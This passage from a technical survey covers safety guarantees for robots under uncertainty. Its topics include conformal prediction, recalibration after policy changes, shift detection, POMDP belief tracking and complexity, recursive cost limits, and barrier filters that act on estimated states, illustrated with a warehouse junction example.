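*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data. A robot that treated the junction as full for 19 steps and as empty on the 20th would also have a long-run miss rate of 5%.

Safe crossings cannot make up for a collision the way good days can make up for an investor's bad one. The method also widens the margin only after a miss. If each crossing counts as one step, the guarantee permits up to 56 misses in the first 1,000 crossings, and several could occur in a row on the first morning in December. Adaptive thresholds are therefore better suited to keeping a margin up to date than to bounding the probability of an accident.

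Dixit and colleagues built adaptive thresholds into a model predictive controller for a simulated drone dodging a thrown frisbee. A forecast ten steps ahead can't be checked until ten steps later, so the controller keeps a separate level for each forecast length and updates it with delayed errors. Their theorem covers only forecasts one step ahead, or 0.05 seconds for a drone that replans 20 times a second, and it assumes that the planner always finds a valid plan.

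That assumption often failed. In 1,000 simulations with an allowed failure probability of 2.5%, the adaptive planner found a feasible plan in 83.8% of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in 99.2% of those. An older method, which treated the forecast errors as Gaussian, found a feasible plan in 97.1% of cases, and the drone avoided the frisbee in all of those. If an infeasible plan counts as a failure, the adaptive planner succeeded about 83% of the time and the Gaussian one 97%.

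The adaptive drone did use much less space. Its closest distance to the frisbee was, on average, about a fifth of the distance for an earlier distributionally robust planner. That earlier planner was feasible in 87.4% of cases. Dixit and colleagues blame the infeasible plans on sudden jumps in the margin when the step size is too large, and suggest adding a backup controller.

### When a new policy changes how people move

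An adaptive threshold can adjust to a shift that the robot causes, but only after the errors have happened. Before replacing a policy, a team would want to know whether the old data still apply. The data often don't, because people may adjust to a new policy just as they may to a new margin.

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) measured this effect in simulated encounters between vehicles that react to one another. They gathered 1,000 calibration runs with controllers that kept no margin for forecast errors, then computed a margin and applied it. They compared this with spreading the same number of runs over four rounds of 250 and recomputing the margin after each round, with or without retraining the forecasting network. Only one vehicle kept a margin in the two-vehicle tests, while all of them did in the three-vehicle tests.

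| Positions outside the margin | Target | Calibrated once | Recalibrated | Recalibrated and retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.0% | 7.1% |

Calibrating once made the margin far too wide with two vehicles and far too narrow with three. The two vehicles never collided but sometimes blocked each other, and only 90.5% of runs succeeded, compared with 97% after recalibration and retraining. With three vehicles, 2.3% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 1% after recalibration alone and none in 200 test runs after both recalibration and retraining.

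Binny and Dixit prove that the rounds converge if a change in the margin causes a smaller change in behaviour, which causes a still smaller change in the next margin. The safety guarantee applies only once the rounds have converged. In the three-vehicle tests without retraining, the margins began to change again in further rounds, so they had not converged.

### A guarantee for every update

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to the rounds before convergence. It uses adversarially robust conformal prediction, which raises the threshold by the most that a bounded change in the data could add to a score. Here the data change because people react to the new policy.

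The method needs a limit on that reaction. It assumes that if no command in the robot's plan changes by more than $\Delta$, nobody's position changes by more than $\beta_T\Delta$ at any time during the run. It also assumes that the commands change by at most $L_U$ times the change in the margin. Together, these mean that widening or narrowing the margin by 1 cm shifts people's paths by at most $\kappa = \beta_T L_U$ cm. If the current margin is $r_j$ and the latest runs give a threshold of $q_j$, the next margin must satisfy

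$$r_{j+1} \ge q_j + \kappa\,|r_{j+1} - r_j|.$$

When the margin is shrinking, the smallest solution is $(q_j + \kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$. Suppose the junction robot starts with a margin of 2 metres, the runs show that 0.6 metres would have been enough, and $\kappa = 0.25$. Going straight to 0.6 metres would be risky, because people's reactions to the change could increase the margin needed by up to 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.35 metres. The formula gives 0.88 metres instead. If later runs also give 0.6 metres, the next two margins are about 0.66 and 0.61 metres.

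If the runs show that the margin was too small, the formula becomes $(q_j - \kappa r_j)/(1-\kappa)$, which overshoots the new threshold. For example, a margin of 0.6 metres and a new threshold of 0.9 metres give a new margin of 1 metre.

To make the guarantee hold with confidence $1-\delta$ for the particular runs collected, the method calibrates at a stricter level, $\alpha - \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ for $n$ runs. Keeping that level positive takes at least 600 runs per update when $\alpha = \delta = 0.05$, and about 15,000 when $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\delta$ stays at 0.05. The confidence applies to each update separately. If each update has a 5% chance of an unlucky sample, the worst-case bound on the chance of at least one unlucky sample reaches 100% after 20 updates.

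In one simulation, a car drove past a pedestrian who moved away from it, while the forecasts ignored this reaction. The target was for 90% of the pedestrian's paths to stay within a margin around the forecast. The new method met this target in every round, and its margin settled near 0.78 in the simulation's units. When the researchers recalibrated without allowing for the reaction, almost no paths stayed inside the margin in the early rounds. The share of paths inside the margin also fell to near zero for two methods that kept the original threshold of about 0.54. These failures are forecast errors rather than collisions, since a pedestrian who steps away from the car can leave the predicted region without being in danger.

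The other simulation had one drone flying among five others. Its margin shrank from 8 metres to about 1 over five updates, and its reward for progress towards the goal rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. But all four methods in the comparison kept every test run safe. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the shift was small because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions with everyone. The researchers set $\kappa$ to 0.6. This meets the $\kappa < 1$ condition for each update's guarantee but not the $\kappa < 1/3$ condition for the convergence theorem, so the theorem can't be used to explain why the margin settled.

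**Whether people react smoothly.** The limit on people's reactions is the hardest assumption to justify. Someone waiting at the corner either steps out or doesn't, and a slightly slower approach by the robot may change that decision and shift the person's path by metres. The theoretical value of $\beta_T$ also grows exponentially with the length of the run. If each step can amplify a difference between two possible paths by 10%, 50 steps can amplify it about 117 times. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues acknowledge that this is too conservative even for moderately long runs, and suggest estimating the constants from data, though this somewhat reduces confidence. Their method also fixes the plan at the start of each run and requires an initial margin that is already safe. The calculation assumes that only the robot's policy changes between rounds, so it doesn't allow for outside changes such as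 new staff.

### Limiting how far a policy may change

*Conformal Policy Control* avoids the need for a limit on people's reactions by using the robot's own action probabilities. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with a safe policy $\pi_0$ whose expected loss is already below the tolerance, and a new policy $\pi_t$ that earns more reward but may be dangerous. They combine the two into

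$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\,|\,x) \propto \min\big(\pi_t(a\,|\,x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\,|\,x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, and $\propto$ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The formula clips the density ratio $\pi_t/\pi_0$ at $\beta$. A very small $\beta$ gives back the safe policy, and a very large one gives the new policy. The clipping happens before the rescaling, so the final ratio can be higher than $\beta$.

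Suppose the junction robot picks one of three speeds for each crossing, and the chance of breaking the half-metre rule is 0.1% at low speed, 0.5% at medium speed and 10% at high speed.

| Policy | Low | Medium | High | Chance of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 18% | 2% | 0.4% |
| New | 10% | 30% | 60% | 6.2% |
| Clipped, $\beta = 2$ | 23% | 68% | 9% | 1.3% |
| Clipped, $\beta = 4$ | 21% | 63% | 17% | 2.0% |
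| Clipped, $\beta = 5$ | 20% | 60% | 20% | 2.3% |

With a tolerance of 2%, the best choice is $\beta = 4$. The team doesn't know the three violation rates, so it estimates the risk from crossings under the safe policy, giving more weight to actions that the clipped policy would take more often. It also adds an imaginary crossing with the largest possible loss and weight, to allow for the case it hasn't seen yet. The team starts with a very small $\beta$ and increases it until the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance.

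Choosing $\beta$ with the same data that estimate the risk could favour values that look safe by luck. The theorem accounts for this with an extra term:

$$\text{expected loss} \le \alpha + \max(\alpha, B-\alpha)\,\epsilon,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ limits how much, in relative terms, the chosen $\beta$ changes on average when one calibration case is replaced. With $\alpha = 0.02$, $B = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the limit is 6.9%, more than three times the tolerance. A small tolerance therefore means little unless the choice of $\beta$ is very stable.

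Importance-weighted estimates are less stable when they depend on rare actions. Out of 1,000 crossings under the safe policy, only about 20 would be at high speed, and the estimate for the most dangerous action would depend on those 20. The weights also become unmanageable if the robot makes many random choices in a row. If the new policy is 10% more likely than the old one to choose each of 100 commands, the individual ratios multiply to about 13,800 for the whole sequence.

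The method can handle people's immediate reactions, such as pedestrians stepping back when the robot drives fast, because the recorded fast crossings already include them. But it assumes that the mix of situations and the consequences of each action stay the same. If people learn over several weeks that the robot now drives faster, the old crossings no longer show how they will respond. Both policies must also give some probability to the same actions, which rules out a controller that always takes the same action in the same situation. The theorem applies to exact weights, which require too much computation, so the experiments used approximations.

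None of the experiments in Conformal Policy Control involved a physical robot. In one set, a program chose which records to learn from in three data sets, one of them about the movements of a robot arm. The method kept the share of forbidden choices near the 20% tolerance and sometimes made predictions more accurate. In another, a small language model searched for sequences of 32 symbols that scored well on an artificial test modelled on biomolecule design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals broke the constraints. Tolerances above 60% slightly improved the search by wasting fewer attempts. These results support the method as a way to explore efficiently, but they provide little evidence about tolerances of 1% or less.

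### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

Prinster and colleagues note that the robot may need recalibration if the mix of situations starts to shift. Knowing when to recalibrate requires a test for such a shift.

In 2021, Alec Farid, Sushant Veer and Anirudha Majumdar proposed a way to detect changed conditions using the PAC-Bayes bound on a policy's expected cost. Costs well above that bound are evidence that conditions have changed. For example, if the simulated robot with the guaranteed limit of 12.1% collides in five of its first ten new environments, the chance of five or more collisions under the old conditions is at most about 0.4%. Adding the 1% chance that the limit is wrong gives a false-alarm probability of at most 1.4%.

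Such a detector ignores changes that don't affect the robot's performance, such as different lighting. Its drawback in this example is that the evidence consists of five collisions. A detector based on near misses would give a warning with less damage.

A team that repeats the test after every run will eventually get a false alarm by chance. The team can prevent this by treating monitoring as a betting game. It starts with one unit of money and, after each crossing, multiplies its money by 2 if the forecast error exceeded the 5% threshold, or by 18/19 if it didn't. If misses are independent and no more frequent than 5%, the expected amount never grows, because 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 18/19 = 1. Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, then limits the chance of ever reaching 100 units to 1%, however long the robot runs.

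Prinster and colleagues recommend *conformal martingales* for detecting shifts. These apply the same idea to the rank of each new score among the earlier ones, and they don't need an assumed miss rate.

Detection takes time. If the miss rate doubles to 10%, the money in this game takes roughly 220 crossings to reach 100 units, and about 22 of those crossings will be misses. If the rate jumps to 30%, it takes about 27 crossings. The team can use a test like this to learn that its calibration is out of date, but the test can't stop the robot in front of a particular person.

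Detecting a change in conditions during a crossing requires an alarm that responds to that crossing. Conformal prediction can limit false alarms if the team records ordinary crossings and scores each one by its most unusual moment. Limiting missed alarms requires recorded failures, as in the drone warning system of Feldman and colleagues. The team cannot estimate a miss rate from data for conditions that nobody has recorded.

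### Keeping the fallback within reach

An alarm is useful only if the robot can still respond to it. Feldman and colleagues had no guarantee that their fallback would work after the alarm. Rohan Sinha, Edward Schmerling and Marco Pavone addressed this in 2023 with a model predictive controller that uses a learned perception system but always keeps a second plan that doesn't rely on it. At every step, the controller may only take an action that leaves the second plan safe, as long as perception errors stay within a stated tolerance. A monitor calibrated with conformal prediction is meant to raise the alarm when the errors exceed that tolerance. The researchers tested the design on a simulated taxiing aircraft.

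This is the logic of a safety filter, with the monitor's delay as an additional constraint. At the junction, suppose the robot and a person approach each other at 1.5 m/s each. The person starts to move in an unfamiliar way when the gap beyond the half metre is 6 metres. The gap closes at 3 m/s, and an emergency stop with braking of 1 m/s² needs 3.375 metres, including the distance the person covers in the meantime. The last moment to start braking is therefore

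$$\frac{6 - 3.375}{3} = 0.875 \text{ seconds}$$

after the unfamiliar movement begins. If the alarm and the brakes together take 0.7 seconds, the robot stops in time. If they take 1 second, it comes to rest about 12 cm from the person. After 2 seconds, it is half a metre away and still at full speed, and braking can't prevent a collision. The detector is right in all three cases.

The crash in Tempe shows how little time there can be to react. At 40 mph and with braking of 7 m/s², the Uber car could have stopped if it had begun braking fully about 1.3 seconds before impact, but its software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact.

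To keep the fallback reachable, the controller has to include the delay $t$ in the gap $d$ that it requires at speed $v$, when people may approach at speed $p$ and the robot brakes at rate $b$:

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{pv}{b} + (v+p)\,t.$$

With a gap of 6 metres and a delay of 1 second, the highest safe speed is 1.4 m/s, so the robot in the example was only slightly too fast. With a delay of 2 seconds, the highest safe speed drops to about 0.77 m/s. A more sensitive detector can shorten the delay and allow a higher speed, but it usually causes more unnecessary stops.

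The unfamiliar condition can also weaken the fallback. If dust on the floor triggers the alarm and also halves the braking deceleration to 0.5 m/s², the robot needs 6.75 metres to stop instead of 3.375. Even an instant alarm at 6 metres would come too late.

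## Why hidden state makes safety harder to define and compute

The calculations so far assume that the robot sees everyone near the junction. In a real warehouse, shelves hide some people, so the robot has to act on a belief about where they might be. A wider margin doesn't always solve this problem, because a robot that would be safe if it could see everyone may have no safe action when it can't. A limit on the robot's average risk may also permit reckless behaviour after particular sensor readings.

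### Updating a belief

After each action, the robot predicts how the state may have changed, then gives more weight to the states that make the new reading likely. In the notation of Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, the update is

$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto Z(s', a_t, o_t) \sum_{s} T(s, a_t, s')\, b_t(s).$$

$T$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to $s'$ after action $a_t$, $Z$ is the probability of observing $o_t$ in the new state, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

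Suppose a person is standing behind the shelf in 2% of crossings. The robot's scanner looks through the gaps between the boxes. It detects a person there with probability 80%, and gives a false alarm with probability 1% when nobody is there. After one empty reading, the probability of a hidden person is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.2}{0.02 \times 0.2 + 0.98 \times 0.99} \approx 0.41\%.$$

If the errors in different readings are independent, a second empty reading lowers the probability to about 0.08%. But if the scanner missed the person because a box blocks its line of sight, a second reading from the same place will miss them too, so the probability stays at about 0.41%.

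A robot that wrongly treats the readings as independent becomes more confident without learning anything. After half a second at ten readings a second, its estimate drops to about 7 in a million, roughly 600 times too low. The mistake is in $Z$, the sensor model, so applying the formula more accurately won't correct it. To get new information, the robot has to move to where it can see through different gaps.

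The 2% comes from records of earlier crossings, so the unknown test distribution matters here too. If hidden people are twice as common in December, the probability of a hidden person after one empty reading roughly doubles, to 0.83%.

The update also requires a known $T$, as Nguyen, Katt and colleagues (2023) point out in *On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*. When they don't know how a person will behave, they treat the parameters of a behaviour model as part of the hidden state and infer them along with the rest of it. Exact calculation is then impractical, so their robot represents its belief with a set of samples, called particles. It picks a particle, simulates one step and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles.

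A small set of particles can miss a rare danger. If the robot keeps 100 particles and each has a 0.41% chance of including a hidden person, there is a 66% chance that none of them does. The robot then estimates the probability of a hidden person as exactly zero, and even an alarm from the scanner cannot raise that estimate unless the model allows new people to arrive. With 1,000 particles, the chance that none includes a hidden person falls below 2%.

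### When two situations look the same

Suppose the robot is too close to the junction to stop and must swerve left or right. One person is hidden, on the left with probability $p$ or on the right with probability $1-p$. The robot's observations so far have the same distribution in both cases.

Let $q$ be the probability that the robot swerves right. Because $q$ can depend only on what the robot has observed and done, it is the same in both cases, however large the network or its memory. The robot fails if it swerves towards the person, so

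$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = p(1-q) + (1-p)q \ge \min(p, 1-p).$$

The inequality holds because the middle expression is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$. If $p = 0.3$, the best policy always swerves left and fails 30% of the time. More training data can improve the estimate of $p$ but can't lower this limit. If nobody knows $p$, the lowest failure rate a policy can guarantee is 50%, by choosing a side at random.

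Looking first helps because the observations can then differ between the two cases. If the total variation distance between their distributions is $d$, the same argument gives a lower limit of $\min(p, 1-p)(1-d)$. For a single reading that points to the correct side 85% of the time, $d$ is 0.7. With $p = 0.5$, this reading reduces the limit from 50% to 15%.

A standard test problem, the Tiger POMDP, has the same structure. An agent must open one of two doors without knowing which has a tiger behind it, and it may listen as often as it likes before choosing. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) discusses a version in which opening a door ends the game. If each sound independently indicates the correct door with probability 85%, an agent that listens until one door has been indicated three more times than the other,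 then opens it, will choose wrongly in about 0.5% of games.

Stopping also removes the limit if stopping is safe wherever the person is. The robot therefore has to look or start braking while it still has room to stop. At 1.5 m/s, that means a gap of 1.125 metres in addition to the half metre for someone standing still.

### Why safe states do not make a safe belief

A shield or reachability calculation that assumes full observability finds the states from which the robot can avoid failure. "Person on the left" and "person on the right" are both in that set, because a robot that knew where the person was could swerve the other way. A belief that assigns 50% to each puts all its probability on safe states, yet every policy fails half the time.

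The same error can occur earlier, while the robot can still stop. The calculation counts driving on as safe in either state, because a robot that knew the state could still swerve later. But if the robot drives on, it ends up too close to stop, without knowing which way to swerve. So checking that an action is safe in every possible state is not enough if "safe" assumes that the robot will know the state afterwards.

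*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) avoids this error by working with sets of possible states. If one policy works for a set $B$ and another works for a set $B'$, the robot can combine them, because it knows from its observations which set of states is possible. It can't do this with policies for individual states, because it doesn't know which state it is in.

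### Questions that need only the possible states

A belief's *support* is the set of states to which it gives positive probability. To update the support, the robot collects every state that could follow from the current set after its action, then discards those incompatible with the new observation. *Optimal Cost Almost-sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2014) gives this rule formally.

Some questions can be answered from the belief's support alone, meaning the set of states it gives nonzero probability. For example, Junges and colleagues ask whether a policy can reach a goal with probability 1 and enter a forbidden state with probability 0. Any chance of failure disqualifies a policy, whether it is 2% or 0.02%, so two beliefs with the same support have the same answer. Beyond the support, the answer depends only on which transitions and observations are possible.

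The guarantee therefore holds under many distribution shifts. It would still hold if hidden people became ten times as common in December, and nobody has to choose the radius of an ambiguity set. It would fail only if something the model treats as impossible happened, such as a person coming through an unmodelled gap between shelves.

The drawback of tracking only the support, the set of possible states, is that a reading has an effect only if it rules out a state. Because the sensor can miss a person behind the shelf, the support still includes that person after a thousand empty readings, even if the detection rate is 99.99%. The robot must treat the corner as occupied until it can see behind the shelf, which in practice means approaching slowly enough to stop.

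The number of sets is also a problem, because 30 states that look alike can form more than a billion of them. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all. Their program searches for sets from which a simple policy leads to an already certified set, certifies those too, and repeats. This worked on models with billions of sets, although the fast version can miss some from which a safe policy exists.

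Supports can give the wrong answer to other questions. Suppose the robot keeps driving past a shape that is equally likely to be a parked trolley or a person, and a person steps in front of it with probability 10% on each pass. The robot will eventually hit a person but never a trolley, so its chance of staying safe forever is 50%. In a model that records only supports, the set {trolley, person} can lead to a collision on every pass and otherwise stays the same, so the model predicts an eventual collision with certainty. This is because it can't represent how the probability of a person falls, to about 4% after 30 uneventful passes. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009) give an abstract example of this kind in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*. Checking a limit such as "at most a 1% chance of collision" also requires the actual probabilities.

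### What algorithms can and cannot compute

When the state is fully observed, algorithms can answer all the questions in the table below in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The table shows what changes when part of the state is hidden and the model has finitely many states, actions and observations.

| Question | With hidden state |
|---|---|
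| Can a policy earn a given expected reward in a limited number of steps? | PSPACE-complete |
| How much discounted reward can a policy earn over an infinite run? | Algorithms can approximate it to any precision |
| Can a policy stay safe forever with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| What is the highest probability of staying safe forever? | Algorithms can approximate it, but can't always tell whether it exceeds a threshold |
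| Can a policy reach a goal with probability 1? | EXPTIME-complete |
| What is the highest probability of ever reaching a goal? | No algorithm can approximate it to within 1/3 for every model |

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proved the limited-horizon result. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. They are even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a polynomial-time algorithm. One source of difficulty is the number of histories a policy may have to respond to. With two possible readings per step, a 100-step crossing has about $10^{30}$ possible histories.

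Over infinite horizons, some questions become undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly for every model. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved this for whether any plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold, and extended the result to several other objectives, including discounted reward and avoiding certain states. According to Fijalkow and colleagues, even approximating the best probability of reaching a goal is impossible in general, because no algorithm can always distinguish models where that probability is above 2/3 from those where it is below 1/3.

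Staying safe is easier to analyse than reaching a goal. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) gives algorithms that approximate the highest probability of staying safe. Any failure happens after a finite number of steps, so calculating this probability over longer and longer runs gives upper bounds that approach the true value. States from which the robot can certainly stay safe, such as the one with the trolley, give lower bounds. An algorithm may therefore show that the highest probability of staying safe is between 98.9% and 99.1%, but no algorithm can always decide whether it is above 99%.

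The EXPTIME-complete entries concern "almost-sure" guarantees, which hold with probability 1. Chatterjee and colleagues completed this set of results. These problems are decidable, but any algorithm needs exponential time in the worst case, and the policy may need memory exponential in the number of states.

Some of these problems get easier if the robot sometimes learns the exact state. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024), in *Revelations*, show that supports are enough to answer a wide range of probability-1 questions if every transition has some chance of revealing the new state. Under the same condition, Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, give an exponential-time method for approximating long-run average reward. No algorithm can do this for POMDPs in general. They apply the method to sensors that report either the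 exact value or nothing, such as a ceiling camera that covers the whole junction but sometimes loses its radio link, but not a scanner that can never see behind one of the shelves.

Fijalkow and colleagues can approximate the probability of reaching a goal if the state, once known, always stays known. This could apply to a robot that observes everything except the weight of its load, which doesn't change during the trip, but not to one working near a person who can walk around unseen.

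These results describe the hardest models, and a particular junction may be much easier. A ten-second crossing also has a fixed length, so the undecidability results don't apply to it. A team can also use the discounted methods, whose limits Fijalkow and colleagues describe as reliable but hard to compute for large models. With a discount factor of 0.99, a discounted failure probability of 1% means the chance of failure within 100 steps is at most about 2.7%.

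A team needs only a policy that it can show to be safe enough, even if better policies exist. For example, a policy of stopping at every blind corner is easy to certify, though far from optimal. Verification programs such as PRISM and Storm can compute valid upper and lower bounds on failure probabilities, though the two bounds are not guaranteed to meet. If the highest acceptable failure probability is 1% and the program returns an upper bound of 0.8%, the team has proved that the requirement can be met in that model.

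*The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* proves that even evaluating a given policy exactly can be hard when the policy has a compact description. But a team can simulate many runs and use the zero-failure rule to put an upper bound on the failure rate in the simulator.

The results rule out a general tool that can compute, for any POMDP, how likely the best policy is to reach its goal. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* concludes that no fast planner can guarantee near-optimal performance on every model, unless some widely held beliefs in complexity theory are wrong. Planners without such guarantees can still work well. Nguyen and colleagues' robot reached near-optimal performance on two tasks with people after a few real-world episodes, although it had full knowledge of its own state and no proven limit on failures.

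### When a cost limit permits gambling

A *constrained POMDP* puts a limit $\hat{c}$ on the expected total cost, as a constrained MDP does. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximises expected reward within that limit:

$$\max_\pi V_R^\pi(b_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_C^\pi(b_0) \le \hat{c}.$$

$V_R^\pi$ and $V_C^\pi$ are the expected total reward and cost. The limit applies only to the starting belief $b_0$, so a policy can take large risks after some readings and offset them with small risks after others.

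Suppose the cost at the junction is 1 if the robot drives past the shelf while a person is behind it, and 0 otherwise. The scanner raises an alarm in about 2.6% of crossings, and after an alarm the chance that a person is there is 62%. If the limit on the average cost is 2%, the robot can ignore the scanner and still meet it, because a person is there in only 2% of crossings.

Driving on after every empty reading uses 0.4 percentage points of the 1% risk limit. If the robot earns a reward for each crossing without a stop, the best policy uses the other 0.6 points by driving on in 37.5% of alarms. The robot then takes a 62% risk in each of those crossings, even though it could stop.

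Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". In their example, a rover chooses between two tunnels. Rocks in tunnel A would cause damage with a cost of 10, and the limit on the expected cost is 5. The probability of rocks is 50%, and the rover's sensor is correct 80% of the time. The expected cost of entering A is therefore 8 after a "rocky" reading and 2 after a "clear" one. These average exactly 5, which meets the limit, so the best policy enters A in both cases because A offers more reward.

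Their remedy is to apply a limit after every reading. The remaining allowance $d$ after history $h_t$ follows

$$d(h_0) = \hat{c}, \qquad d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t, a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the expected cost of the latest action. After every history that can occur, the expected future cost $V_C^\pi(b_t)$ must be no larger than $d(h_t)$. At the junction, with $\gamma = 1$ and a limit of 1%, the allowance is still 1% after an alarm. Driving on would cost 62%, so the robot must stop. After an empty reading it would cost 0.41%, so the robot may proceed.

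Ho and colleagues compared their solver for constrained POMDPs with a standard one. The table gives the share of runs in which the standard solver's policy exceeded the constraint limit, both when the solver planned once and when it replanned at every step. The new solver's policies never exceeded the limit.

| Problem | Overspent, one plan | Overspent, replanned | Reward, one standard plan | Reward, new solver |
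|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified tunnels | 51% | 0% | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Tiger with costs | 75% | 14% | −1.7 | −5.8 |
| Collecting rocks, small | 51% | 78% | 10.4 | 6.5 |
| Collecting rocks, medium | 41% | 18% | 12.0 | 11.8 |
| Collecting rocks, large | 36% | 20% | 10.8 | 6.6 |
| Larger tunnels | 50% | 31% | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The standard solver only had to meet the limit on average, so these percentages measure how often that limit allows risky behavior, not how often the solver made errors. Replanning usually helped, but it made the results worse in the small rock problem.

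Rewards in the last column are lower because the recursive limit rules out profitable gambles and because the new solver searches more slowly, and on some problems may never finish. When the limit on the medium rock problem was too high to matter, the new solver guaranteed a reward of only 14.9 after five minutes, compared with 23.9 for an unconstrained solver.

Discounting weakens the recursive limit over time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an unused allowance of 1% grows to 2.7% after 100 steps, so the robot may take larger risks late in a run. In *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Gan and Mandal (2026) instead set a fixed limit on expected future cost for each state and apply it every time the robot reaches that state, as if the run were starting again.

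Their limits make memory useful even with full observability. Suppose trips from a visitors' area must involve no further risk, trips from a staff area may involve some, and both pass through the same aisle. Under a policy based only on the current state, the robot must avoid all risk in that aisle. If the policy also uses a record of where the trip began, the robot can drive faster on staff trips. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, but that an algorithm can compute a nearly optimal policy with memory in polynomial time. This result is for models with a finite number of fully observed states, so it doesn't carry over directly to POMDPs, which can have infinitely many beliefs.

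Recursive limits also depend on the sensor model. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and a box blocks two readings in a row. A robot that treats the readings as independent will compute a risk of 0.08% and drive on, although the true risk is 0.41%.

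## Safety filters that act on an estimated state

A control barrier function depends on numbers such as the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest person. Real robots only have estimates of these, which a program called an observer computes by running a model of the robot and correcting it with each sensor reading. If engineers put the estimates straight into the barrier condition, the filter keeps the *estimated* state safe, but the true state may still be unsafe.

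Suppose the junction robot is driving towards a stationary person and overestimates the gap by 20 cm. Its barrier function $h$ is the room left over after an emergency stop. The filter never lets the estimated $h$ fall below zero, but the true $h$ is 20 cm lower, so the robot may stop 30 cm from the person instead of 50. Errors in speed have a similar effect. At 1.5 m/s, an emergency stop with braking of 1 m/s² takes 1.125 metres. If the estimated speed is 1.4 m/s, the filter leaves only 0.98 metres for the stop.

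Agrawal and Panagou (2022), in *Safe and Robust Observer-Controller Synthesis using Control Barrier Functions*, tested safety filters on a real quadrotor, a small one that had to fly a figure of eight without hitting a physical barrier. With an ordinary barrier filter acting on the estimated state, the drone slowed down as it approached the barrier but still crashed into it. It stayed clear when the filter allowed for estimation errors. The ordinary filter also failed in a simulation without noise or disturbances, where the observer received only the position and had to infer the velocity.

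### Adding a margin for the estimation error

The simplest remedy is to make the barrier condition stricter by an amount that depends on the largest possible error. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, require

$$\dot h(\hat x, u) - \epsilon\,(c_1 + c_2\|u\|) \ge -h(\hat x),$$

written here for the simplest barrier condition. $\hat x$ is the estimate, $u$ the command and $\epsilon$ the error bound. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ limit how quickly the terms of the condition change with the state. The allowance grows with the size of the command because the effect of a command can depend on a state that the robot doesn't know exactly.

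At the junction, if only the gap is uncertain, the allowance is $\epsilon$. With an estimated gap of 2 metres and a speed of 1.5 m/s, the ordinary filter requires the robot to brake at 0.42 m/s² or more. An error bound of 20 cm raises this minimum to 0.55 m/s².

Dean and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated Segway that had to keep its tilt within limits. When they shifted the measured tilt angle by 0.2, the ordinary filter let the Segway leave the safe set and the robust filter did not. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and tilt. However, the largest error in the robust filter's run was 0.201, just above the assumed bound of 0.2, so the theorem didn't cover that run.

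The theorem requires an error bound that holds everywhere in the safe set, but tests of learned models usually report an average error. A model with an average error of 2 cm could still be wrong by 50 cm somewhere in that set. The method also assumes that each measurement determines the state uniquely, but a single laser scan of a shelf can't show whether someone is standing behind it.

Agrawal and Panagou drop the requirement that one measurement determine the state, because an observer can combine readings over time. Their first design keeps the estimate inside a smaller safe set by requiring $h(\hat x)$ to be at least the error bound times the fastest rate at which $h$ can change with the state. As the observer converges, the error bound shrinks and the robot may move closer to the obstacle. Their second design searches for a single command that satisfies the barrier condition in every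 state consistent with the estimate and its error bound. They found that either design can be the less conservative one, depending on the starting conditions and how fast the observer converges.

The real drone used the single-command design. Its error bound came from a Kalman filter, a standard estimator that represents uncertainty as a bell curve. The researchers assumed that the true state always lay inside the filter's 99.8% confidence region, so the flight relied on a probabilistic bound, although the theorem assumes a guaranteed one.

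Their method computes the single command by assuming that it is always clear in which direction each command improves safety. This is true of braking for someone straight ahead, but not of swerving around a hidden person who may be on either side, because no single command is safe in both cases. A margin therefore works well when the robot is unsure how far away a person is, but not when it is unsure which side they are on.

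### Calibrating the margin from recorded runs

Someone still has to supply the error bound. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, calibrate it from data and combine it with Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Their method has five steps:

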